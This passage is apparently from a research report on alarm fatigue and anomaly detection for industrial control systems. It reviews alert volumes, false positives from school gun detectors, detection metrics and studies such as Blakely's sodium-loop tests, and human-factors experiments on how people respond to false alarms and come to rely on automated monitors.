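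Even the 0.01% overstates how often attacks succeeded, because one attack can set off many alerts. When an intruder broke into a database server in November 2021, the monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, nearly all for the same kind of login attempt. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts, despite their huge volume, could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

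The centre is an unusual case because researchers anywhere in the world may connect to parts of its network, which exposes it to constant probing and makes legitimate traffic look odd. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent measurement from an ordinary business, a company that runs business software for its customers. One security tool on 44 of the company's servers raised 15,060 alerts in less than six days. An attack staged for the study accounted for 1,866 of them. The other 13,194, nearly 2,300 a day, came from customers using the software and administrators maintaining it.

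Uetz and colleagues suggest that harmless causes, such as a misconfigured program or a nightly job, may set off the same rule hundreds of times, whereas an intruder who moves through several steps tends to set off different rules. Across eight sets of alerts, they ranked each alert by how many different rules had matched on the same machine or address within about an hour, which gave a mean AUC of 0.87. Ranking alerts by rarity gave 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The rarity result may not carry over to real networks, because attack alerts were common in several of the datasets. Yang and colleagues, whose data came from years of normal operation, found that rare patterns did help to isolate true attacks.

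Published alert volumes differ partly because they count different things. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds no standard benchmark for alert volume, and reports range from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand. One of its sources gives about 100 for the median organisation and almost 1,000 for the largest. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 24,000 a day at a single research centre unless some organisations count every alert and others count only those left after filtering.

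*SherAgent* (2026) reports that one operations centre received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025. After filters had removed duplicates and low-priority alerts, hundreds a day still needed manual investigation. Analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each serious alert. Even at ten minutes each, 200 such alerts would fill more than four eight-hour shifts. In a sample of 596 alerts, over half had no precedent that could have helped an analyst judge them.

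None of these networks controls a power plant or a waterworks. Industrial networks have fewer users and run the same programs day after day, so harmless events should set off fewer alarms there. The size of the difference is uncertain, and Lenz and colleagues cite research suggesting that industrial traffic is less regular than engineers often assume.

### Objects that look like weapons

Cameras add another source of error because harmless objects can look like dangerous ones in a single image. Missile warning satellites have similarly mistaken sunlight for rocket launches. The best-documented recent cases come from American schools, where software scans security camera footage for guns, much as a plant's software might scan footage of a fence for intruders.

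On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of Doritos when the school's gun detection system, made by Omnilert, flagged him. According to a Baltimore County Public Schools timeline (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 pm, and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who had missed the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer. The first police arrived at 7:23. Officers drew their guns and detained four teenagers, who sued the school district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026.

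Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag alone, The Banner reported. Omnilert said the lighting on the bag had contributed. The company's own staff looked at the image and forwarded it, so human review did not stop the error at first. A company spokesperson told CBS News, in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the object closely resembled a gun and that the system had "operated as designed".

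The students' complaint alleges that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The district's record suggests that this rating does not mean nine out of ten such alerts show a real gun. The software scans images from 9,500 cameras and had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes the other 99% as false positives, which slightly overstates the finding, because an alert that correctly spots a police officer's holstered gun would also need no call. Even so, very few of the alerts can have involved a threat.

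A clarinet caused a similar alarm at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. Software from the company ZeroEyes mistook the instrument for a gun, and the school went into lockdown even though the company has human analysts check every detection (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). The principal then asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the way the student held the clarinet may have mattered as much as its shape.

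In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot two other students, one fatally, and then himself. The school was using Omnilert's software, which is sensitive to anything that resembles a gun, but Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the software raised no alarm because the gun was never in view of a camera running it.

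## How much do current detectors catch when false alarms are kept few?

In a 2026 test that limited false alarms to about three a day, the best classical statistical detectors flagged nearly every altered reading in seven of nine simulated attacks on a real industrial test loop. The best neural networks flagged at most 12% of the altered readings in any of the nine attacks, and no detector caught an attack that replayed old readings. Few studies show how much detectors catch at a tolerable number of false alarms, because most report scores that are little help in judging this.

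### Scores that flatter a detector

AUC is the probability that a detector scores an attack moment higher than a normal one. It averages the detector's performance over every threshold, including those that no operator would choose because they would flag half of all normal moments.

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks when false alarms are kept few. Suppose one detector scores 80% of attack moments above every normal moment and gives the other 20% random scores. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A second detector scores every attack moment above 90% of normal moments but below the remaining 10%, so its AUC is also 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first detector catches about 80% of attack moments and the second catches none. The second starts catching attacks only at a false-positive rate of 10%, or 288 false alarms a day if it makes a decision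 every 30 seconds.

An alarm budget avoids this problem. The tester chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate in advance, sets the threshold as low as that limit allows, and reports the detection rate at that threshold.

Another common score, F1, combines the detection rate $d$ and the predictive value $v$ at a single threshold:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,d\,v}{d+v}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either number is low. Many studies inflate it with a step called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the tester credits it with flagging the whole attack. Here is an invented recording of ten moments, with an attack from the fourth to the eighth:

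| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Detector's alarms | | | | | alarm | | | | | alarm |
| Alarms after adjustment | | | | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm | | alarm |

The detector flagged one of the five attack moments and raised one false alarm, giving a detection rate of 20%, a predictive value of 50% and an F1 of 0.29. Adjustment raises these scores to 100%, 83% (five of six alarms counted as correct) and 0.91, although the operator would have received the same two alarms.

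According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment dates from 2018 and is based on the idea that one alert during an attack may be enough for staff to react in time. This is a fair way to count detected attacks, but it also counts the moments a detector missed during an attack as true alarms, which makes false alarms look like a smaller share of all alarms.

The effect is extreme when attacks are long. A detector that flags 1% of moments at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one moment in an attack that lasts 600. If such attacks fill a tenth of a recording, random flagging gets an adjusted F1 of about 0.96. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) obtained an adjusted F1 of 0.89 from random scores on artificial data. The score fell to 0.28 when the detector had to flag at least a fifth of an attack to receive full credit.

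*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score for cases where one warning per attack is enough. The score combines the share of attacks detected with the predictive value, which is the share of flagged moments that fall within an attack. In the ten-moment example, the detection rate is then 100%, and the predictive value stays at 50%.

A detector can score poorly even when whole attacks are counted. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes a detector tested on recordings from HAI, an industrial testbed that combines real equipment with simulation. It detected between 35% and 80% of the attacks in each recording, and 57% on average. Operators would have received no alarm for more than four attacks in ten, though the paper calls this performance robust.

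### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a sodium loop

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory measured detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a limit he set before seeing any results. He used the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 channels (measurements and commands). He also used a real test loop with 143 channels that circulates liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors.

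Blakely altered some of the readings or commands in recordings of normal operation, rather than attacking either process, and checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered recordings flagged the altered moments. He devised nine kinds of alteration from an analysis of how the sodium loop's controls could become unsafe, but two needed equipment that the simulator lacks.

Each alteration came in four levels of severity. A computer drew the size of each change at random, using the formula

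$$x=\ell+S\,b$$

where $\ell$ is the bottom of the channel's permitted range, $S$ is the width of that range, and $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At the first level, the draws vary as much as the channel does in normal operation. At the second, their standard deviation is about a sixth of the permitted range. For one simulator channel, that is 17% of the range, compared with about 5% in normal operation. The third level pushes values towards the limits, and the fourth allows them to go beyond.

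Blakely's main results use the second level, because changes at this level are often far from normal but never cross a fixed limit. A simple limit alarm, which he tested on the sodium loop, raised no false alarms but caught none of them. Even at the fourth level, it typically flagged only 11% of altered moments.

The eleven detectors belong to four families. The classical family contains four methods from statistics and simple machine learning. The neural family has an autoencoder, which compresses the readings and then reconstructs them, and a network that forecasts the next readings. Dependency detectors learn which channels normally move together, and causal detectors estimate which channels affect which others.

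The table gives the best result in each family at the 0.1% budget. The first number is the percentage of altered moments flagged on the sodium loop, and the second is the percentage on the simulator.

| What the attacker does | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts several temperature sensors together | 100 / – | 12 / – | 2 / – | 100 / – |
| Adds an oscillation to flow readings | 6 / 100 | 1 / 34 | 0 / 84 | 4 / 100 |
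| Makes small changes to targets, as an operator might | 100 / 100 | 12 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 65 / 100 |
| Drives a control loop towards instability | 100 / 100 | 1 / 90 | 2 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| Shifts related channels so that they still agree | 100 / 100 | 2 / 41 | 2 / 100 | 9 / 83 |
| Freezes sensors at abnormal values | 100 / – | 10 / – | 2 / – | 0 / – |
| Makes sensors less precise and adds noise | 100 / 100 | 0 / 79 | 100 / 100 | 7 / 100 |
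| Replays old readings | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Adds slow drift and dropouts | 100 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 2 / 100 | 17 / 100 |

Every detector family caught slow drift perfectly on the simulator, but only the classical family did so on the sodium loop. A vendor who tested only on the simulator could therefore truthfully report perfect results that would not hold on the loop. The classical detectors also did much worse on the loop in one case, flow oscillation, where their best result fell from 100% to 6%.

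Choosing the best member of each family favours the classical family, because it has four detectors and the others have two each. Blakely left out one causal method because it produced too few distinct scores. The best member may also differ from row to row. An operator who ran all four classical detectors, each with its own 0.1% false-alarm limit, could receive up to four times as many false alarms as with one. Several causal results are also unstable. Four on the sodium loop changed by more than six percentage points when Blakely left out one of five repeat runs.

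Detectors that ranked higher on the simulator had some tendency to rank higher on the sodium loop. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs changed order between the two. The agreement across all budgets would arise by chance about one time in 41, but that rises to about one in six when the comparison is restricted to the second severity level. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one. On this evidence, simulator results may help an operator decide which detectors to try first, but she can't use them to predict how much those detectors will catch.

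### Why classical statistics beat neural networks

Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the four classical methods, finds the main patterns in how a plant's readings vary together. It then rebuilds each new set of readings from those patterns, and the residual is the part it can't rebuild. If a pump's power and the flow through it normally rise together, high power with low flow leaves a large residual, even when each reading is within its usual range.

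A few fixed patterns describe a plant well if it always runs the same way. In the sodium loop's record, 96.4% of the segments were steady operation and none were startups or shutdowns, so there were hardly any of the more complicated relationships, ones that change between operating modes, that a neural network can learn. Blakely expects neural networks to outperform fixed patterns at plants that change modes often, but his data can't test that.

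Steady data may also be bad for training neural networks. A year earlier, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same sodium loop in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*. Their networks learned to predict nearly constant values, which made attacks hard to distinguish from measurement noise. So they trained the networks only on periods when many readings were changing, discarding 80–90% of the steady data.

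The settings may explain part of the gap too. In the 2026 test, the autoencoder had to compress each set of readings into just four numbers, while PCA kept enough patterns to account for 95% of the variation. Blakely never tuned the networks' settings, so these results don't show the best a neural detector could do.

The autoencoder also provides a real example of a misleading AUC. Its AUC on frozen sensors was a high 0.965, but at the second severity level and the 0.1% false-alarm budget, neither neural detector flagged more than about 10% of the altered moments.

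### Replayed readings and constant offsets

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later sends them to the control room in place of the live ones. A tank could overflow while the screen shows yesterday's level. Blakely does not explain why every detector missed this attack, but the 2025 report notes that replayed data pass validity checks because they were valid when recorded. The detectors in the 2026 test had also trained on the full record of normal operation, so they had probably learned from the same readings that the attack replayed.

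Blakely's test may have made replay harder to catch than it would be at a plant. He replaced readings in a recording of steady operation, with nothing wrong in the loop behind them. A real attacker would presumably use replay to hide something, such as an open valve, and sensors outside the attacker's control might show the effects. The result is good evidence that these detectors miss the replayed readings themselves, but weaker evidence that they would miss a whole attack.

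The failure of one classical method, change-point detection, has a simple mathematical explanation. It scores how quickly readings change from one moment to the next, how quickly that change itself changes, and how much the readings vary over a short period. Suppose an attacker adds 50 mm to every reading from the imaginary water tank. Levels of 700, 702 and 699 mm become 750, 752 and 749 mm. The steps between them are still +2 and −3, because

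$$(x_{t+1}+c)-(x_t+c)=x_{t+1}-x_t$$

The constant $c$ disappears, so the detector can score only the jump when the attack starts or stops. When the attack shifted related channels together, the detector's AUC on the sodium loop was 0.500 at all four severity levels, the same as guessing.

Change-point detection had a perfect AUC on four attacks, but on an attack that froze sensors its AUC was about 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A healthy sensor always fluctuates a little, so a frozen one changes less than normal. PCA, which compares the levels of readings instead of the steps between them, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same attack. A plant that picks two detectors from the top of a ranking may therefore gain little if both measure the same thing.

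Comparing a reading with the behavior of the plant's own controls can also expose an offset. Blakely, Li and colleagues added 5°C and some noise to one temperature reading on the sodium loop, which raised it above the point where a nearby heater should switch off. The heater stayed on because the pipe had not actually warmed up, and this mismatch revealed the false reading. They demonstrated this on a few cases and did not measure a false-alarm rate.

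### What the 0.1% results leave uncertain

The detectors may raise more false alarms in practice than the budget allows, because Blakely set their thresholds using the same recordings they were trained on. More flexible models tend to fit their training data more closely, so the excess could differ between model families. Drift could also raise false-positive rates later, as it did on the SWaT recordings, and Blakely's test didn't measure how many false alarms his detectors would raise the following month.

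The synthetic attacks were made by editing a recording, so the plant could not react to them. If an attacker changes a command to a real valve, the flow changes and other controllers try to compensate, but in an edited recording the other channels keep their original values. Blakely says it is unclear whether this makes such attacks easier or harder to detect. Simulation may account for only part of the difference in detection between the two processes, since one is a chemical plant and the other a sodium loop.

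The table shows the percentage of altered moments that were flagged, not the percentage of attacks an operator would notice. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 120 an hour, so a 6% detection rate means about seven alarms in an hour-long attack. At the 0.1% false-alarm limit, normal operation produces an average of 0.12 false alarms an hour, or about one every eight hours, so an operator would probably notice seven in one hour. If the alarms were spread evenly, an operator might well have noticed the flow oscillation on the sodium loop that classical detectors were counted as missing, and the four attacks in which a neural detector flagged 10–12% of moments.

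But the same 6% could mean that a detector flagged six attacks out of a hundred from start to finish and missed the other 94 entirely. Blakely's percentages don't distinguish between these possibilities, and the difference matters a great deal to a plant. This ambiguity doesn't affect the zeros for replay.

### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between simulated and real data with a larger set of detectors. They tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the same chemical simulator and on recordings from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant data contained real process faults, such as clogging, overheating and operator errors, some of which the researchers caused on purpose.

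The average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the plant, and no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the three sets of plant recordings. Hartung and colleagues give three main reasons. Real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than simulated ones. Real faults developed gradually, while the simulator introduces them as sudden, lasting steps. The plant's controllers also partly hid the faults. If a tank leaks, for instance, a controller may hold the level steady by opening the inlet further, so the leak shows up only in the valve position.

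Even 0.532 overstates how well the methods work, because faults were present between 25% and 41% of the time in the plant test data, far more than at a working plant. Under the ordinary definition of F1, an alarm that never switched off would score 0.40 to 0.58 on these recordings, with an average of 0.50. Hartung and colleagues used a version that penalises one long alarm covering several faults, so the constant alarm would score lower in their test. Still, the typical method was not much better than a very poor one. High scores on the simulator are also suspect, because an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it in earlier work that the paper cites.

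Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms classical methods on real data, which appears to contradict Blakely. They compare the best deep method on each set of recordings (an average F1 of 0.624) with the best classical one (0.562). Because they tested 26 deep methods and only four classical ones, the best deep method would usually win even if the two groups were equally good. An operator also has to choose a method before seeing the results. The deep method with the highest average across all three sets scored 0.590, which reduces the lead over the best classical method from 0.062 to 0.028.

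The group averages are even closer. In *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), the classical methods average 0.548, while the five groups of deep methods range from 0.482 to 0.564. The classical group ranks first on the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines predictive value and detection rate over all thresholds. The abstract of the *Supporting Information*, posted four months before the conference, says that simple techniques such as PCA often match or beat more complex models. The published paper omits that sentence, but the numbers support it.

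Differences in method could account for the rest of the disagreement. Hartung and colleagues looked for faults and tuned each method for up to 24 hours, while Blakely looked for imitation attacks and used the same settings throughout. Hartung and colleagues also didn't set a limit on false alarms, so we can't tell from their results which methods would do best at three false alarms a day.

Like Blakely's later paper, the 2025 Argonne report found that neural detectors did badly on the sodium loop, but the two share a lead author and a facility, so they are hardly independent evidence. The report tested four detectors on 12 kinds of attack. Change-point detection had the highest mean AUC (0.785), followed by the forecasting network (0.636), a dependency detector (0.621) and the autoencoder (0.580). The report sets no limit on false alarms, so even an AUC of 0.785 could correspond to almost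 any detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

The two Argonne studies differ most on attacks that make sensors less precise. These were the hardest to detect in the 2025 study, with a mean AUC of 0.592, but the best classical detector in the 2026 study caught them every time. In the earlier study, Blakely and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. If a sensor reports 23.5°C instead of 23.47291°C, the small natural fluctuations disappear, and change-point detection scores the altered data as more normal than the real data. The later study included other classical methods, which don't all depend on those fluctuations.

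More data from working plants would help settle such disagreements. *NoBOOM*, the collection that includes the Munich recordings, also contains labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

### How little a perfect score can prove

Suppose a detector catches all $n$ attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching every one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result is the solution of

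$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector catches all n attacks in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln(0.05). A detector that caught all 36 attacks in the SWaT recordings could therefore still miss up to about 8% of similar attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss, and a single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

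Real attacks are too rare to provide 300 test cases soon. Seven or eight known cyberattacks physically disrupt infrastructure worldwide each year, so 300 would take about 40 years to accumulate, even if every victim had the same detector.

Simulated attacks are easier to produce, but testers can overcount them. Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, planned 50 one-hour episodes for each kind of attack. Each episode yields about 70 overlapping windows of data, or 3,500 in all, but neighbouring windows share about 96% of their content, so Blakely counts only the 50 episodes as independent trials. If a detector caught all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 6%. Counting every window as a trial would put that bound below 0.1%.

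Lucky scores are also more likely when there are few attacks. Lyu assigned random scores to 250 recordings that each contained a single anomaly. One random attempt reached at least 90% of the best real detector's AUC on 4% of the recordings, but the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. Researchers who train a detector many times and publish only the best run benefit from the same effect. The area under the precision–recall curve was much harder to inflate this way. The best of 41 attempts reached the 90% threshold on only 8% of recordings.

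The same bound applies to false alarms. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm every six months, a plant would need to run it for about 18 months without any. This is slow but feasible because plants have plenty of normal operation to test on, whereas attacks have to be invented. The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks. Testing a detector on 300 versions of the nine alterations in Blakely's study would show little about how well it catches a tenth kind. None of these tests measure the harder case of an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it.

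## Do people stop responding after repeated false alarms in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people often ignore alarms that are mostly false when they have no way to check them. Far fewer people ignore them when checking takes only a few seconds. Psychologists call slower or less frequent response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a name taken from a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. Most participants in these experiments were students who ran an imaginary plant or aircraft for a small payment, so the results may not apply to a control room.

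### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001) suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* that trust in a warning system may have two separate parts, compliance with its alarms and reliance on its silences. In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. For the imaginary monitor with 40 hits and 120 false alarms, 25% of alarms were true and 99.9% of silences were correct, so a rational operator would doubt its alarms but still trust its silences.

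Meyer's own participants were less rational than that. They were students who used a warning light to help sort items in a simulated production task. They partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones until the experiment ended.

### A simulated chemical plant

The most detailed evidence comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with 256 participants. Each participant used some mental arithmetic to order chemicals for a simulated plant while containers of the finished product passed a control station. The alarm system showed a red light if it classified a container as faulty and a green light if it did not. The participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

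The alarm system always had a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%. Manzey and colleagues varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, so 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of alarms were true. Each participant worked at one of these levels. Participants first learned the odds by practising on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each wrong decision, and were then told the true figures.

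In the first experiment, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded on average to about 16% of alarms at the lowest level and almost all at the two highest. But participants varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, three responded to nearly all, and the other 16 fell in between.

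Earlier experiments also found mixed behaviour. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss gave 138 students alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all alarms or none. Bliss and two colleagues published a similar result in 1995.

Matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 30% of them makes the right decision 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Manzey and colleagues suspect that people who respond to some alarms are reluctant to ignore them all and hope to catch a few real faults by chance.

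Over 60% of participants in the first chemical plant experiment showed all-or-nothing behaviour, a much higher share than in Bliss's study. Experience may make such behaviour more common. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an automated aid that looked for people in drone photographs. Its alarms were true 70% of the time, which the students had to discover for themselves. In the first 25 trials, four students accepted more than 90% of alarms without looking at the photographs. In the last 25, about 16 did. Repeated use of an imperfect alarm can therefore make people trust it more, if most of its alarms turn out to be true.

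### Checks, effort and workload

In the other three experiments, participants could check a container before deciding. The check was always accurate, but they couldn't order chemicals during it.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Main response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Ignored the alarm |
| 2 | 80 | Check took about 8 seconds | Checked |
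| 3 | 60 | Check took about 14 seconds | Checked |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with a third task added | Ignored the alarm |

Letting participants check the alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no participant ignored more than 90% of them. Oddly, participants also made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to 82% when 70% were true, because they checked less often when they expected an alarm to be true.

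When the check took nearly twice as long, participants checked only slightly less often, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace coolant, which took at least 40 seconds each time. At the 10% level, they now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%, but at the 30% level checking was still the most common response. Bliss had also found that a harder main task changed response rates, but only modestly.

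These results suggest that an operator's other duties matter at least as much as the effort of a single check.

### Small penalties and large ones

Participants in the chemical plant experiment gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so they lost as many points for missing a fault as for reworking a container needlessly. Under this scoring, participants would earn the most points on average by responding only when an alarm was more likely to be true than false.

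The 16 people who ignored nearly all their alarms were therefore earning as many points as they could, or close to it, and those at the 50% level lost no points by ignoring them. Ignoring alarms also left them more time to order chemicals, which earned 1.5 points an order. If missing a fault had instead lost people 100 times as many points as a needless rework, responding would have been the better choice whenever more than about 1% of alarms were true, so everyone should have responded to every alarm, even at the 10% level.

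The first experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would ignore alarms about a catastrophe. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that equal penalties may have led participants to ignore more alarms.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust to the penalties they face. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly participants interrupted a tracking task to respond to a warning. Participants earned bonuses and penalties for both tasks. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. According to Manzey and colleagues, fast responses predominated when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slow ones when only 25% were. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they had set. If so, higher stakes should make people respond faster, although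 the experiment did not test stakes beyond small rewards.

People may also dislike misses more than their pay justifies. In the second chemical-plant experiment, participants whose alarms were 90% true often responded without checking, accepting a 10% risk of a needless rework. Those whose alarms were 10% true nearly always checked, although ignoring an alarm carried the same 10% risk of an error and the same penalty.

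This caution probably lost them points. In a block of 100 containers at the lowest level, about 42 set off an alarm, and four of those containers were faulty. Checking all 42 instead of ignoring them would have avoided four wrong decisions, worth 16 points. But at the three lowest levels, participants completed about 14 fewer chemical orders per block than in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. They may have been thinking like operators of a real chemical plant. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people find it easier to excuse an error made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

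Other differences from real plants probably make the experiments too optimistic about how operators would respond. Even in the worst condition, participants met a true alarm every few minutes. The water plant with one attack in ten years has about 10,500 false alarms for each true one, a far higher ratio than in any of these experiments. At that ratio, ignoring alarms would be rational unless missing an attack did more than 10,500 times as much harm as responding needlessly. Responding was also easier in the experiment, where it took a few clicks, than in a plant, where an operator may have to send someone out to a pump.

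The stakes at a plant probably make operators more willing to respond than these students were, but the rarity of true alarms and the work of responding probably make them less willing. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so it matters which kind of error does more to disrupt how people use the monitor. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report they published as a journal article the following year. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read.

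One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Students with the false-alarm-prone device took 1.91 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those with the miss-prone device and 0.82 for those with no alarm. The false-alarm group was also less accurate than the other two, so these students would have done better without the alarm. They still responded to it, though, reporting 93% of the failures it caught. Dixon and colleagues think they were slower because they read the gauge themselves before responding.

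False alarms also reduced reliance. Even in trials without any alarm, students whose device gave false alarms steered worse than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They could safely have ignored it whenever the device was silent, because the device never missed a failure. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. The groups had only about eight students each, and half of all trials contained a failure, so the exact sizes of these effects are not very informative.

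One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to distrust the whole device. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to remove that difference in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it, so that both kinds of error were equally visible. In two of the groups, the green "no threat" cue was right 90% of the time, but students relied on it only in the group where 95% of red cues were right, not in the one where 75% were. False alarms made students trust the green cue less even when misses were just as easy to see. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect in the chemical plant, but they hadn't designed their experiments to look for it.

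Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that misses were harmful enough to justify some extra false alarms, which is nearly the opposite of what Dixon and colleagues concluded. Student pilots did a steering task while an automated alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert had ten misses and ten false alarms over 80 aircraft. The other, which had a lower threshold, had four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

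The two results may be compatible. In the pilots' second version, 72% of alerts were true, while the false-alarm-prone device in the joystick study was right only 56% of the time and went off in 80% of normal trials. A moderate increase in false alarms may be acceptable when most alarms are true, but real plants are far from meeting that condition.

People's response to warnings also doesn't always fall steadily as false alarms increase. In an experiment with false alarms in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether reliability was high or low. The paper cites some simulator studies in which drivers complied less with less reliable warnings, and others in which the number of false alarms made little difference.

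### Trusting a silent monitor

When threats are rare, even a poor monitor's silence is almost always correct, so people may stop looking for threats themselves. Psychologists call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures of an automated system if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. This happened only when people had other tasks. Those who only monitored the system detected its failures very efficiently in both cases.

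A later experiment was closer to conditions at a plant, where a failure may happen once in years. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once while participants steered, managed fuel and watched the engines in a flight simulation. Participants detected this failure less well than people detected engine malfunctions under manual control. They were also more likely to notice it when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, and a control-room shift lasts many times longer. Participants who only had to watch the engines did equally well in both periods.

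In the drone study by Schuler and Yang, students came to rely more on the aid even though it often missed threats. It failed to flag 11 of 32 threats, and when it gave no alert, it was correct 84% of the time. In the first quarter of the experiment, eight of the 41 students accepted more than 90% of these non-alerts without looking at the photographs, and by the last quarter 20 did. They gained time for their other task and scored higher on it, but they became no better at finding threats.

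Seeing a monitor fail may make people more careful only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants found and fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. If the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper describes the pattern as suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in their work, and learning how the previous round had gone did not correct that confidence.

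The best recent evidence on AI alerts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, who each judged a queue of 25 emails. One group saw the AI agent's verdict and reasons for each email, and a control group did not. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue: one real threat labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious.

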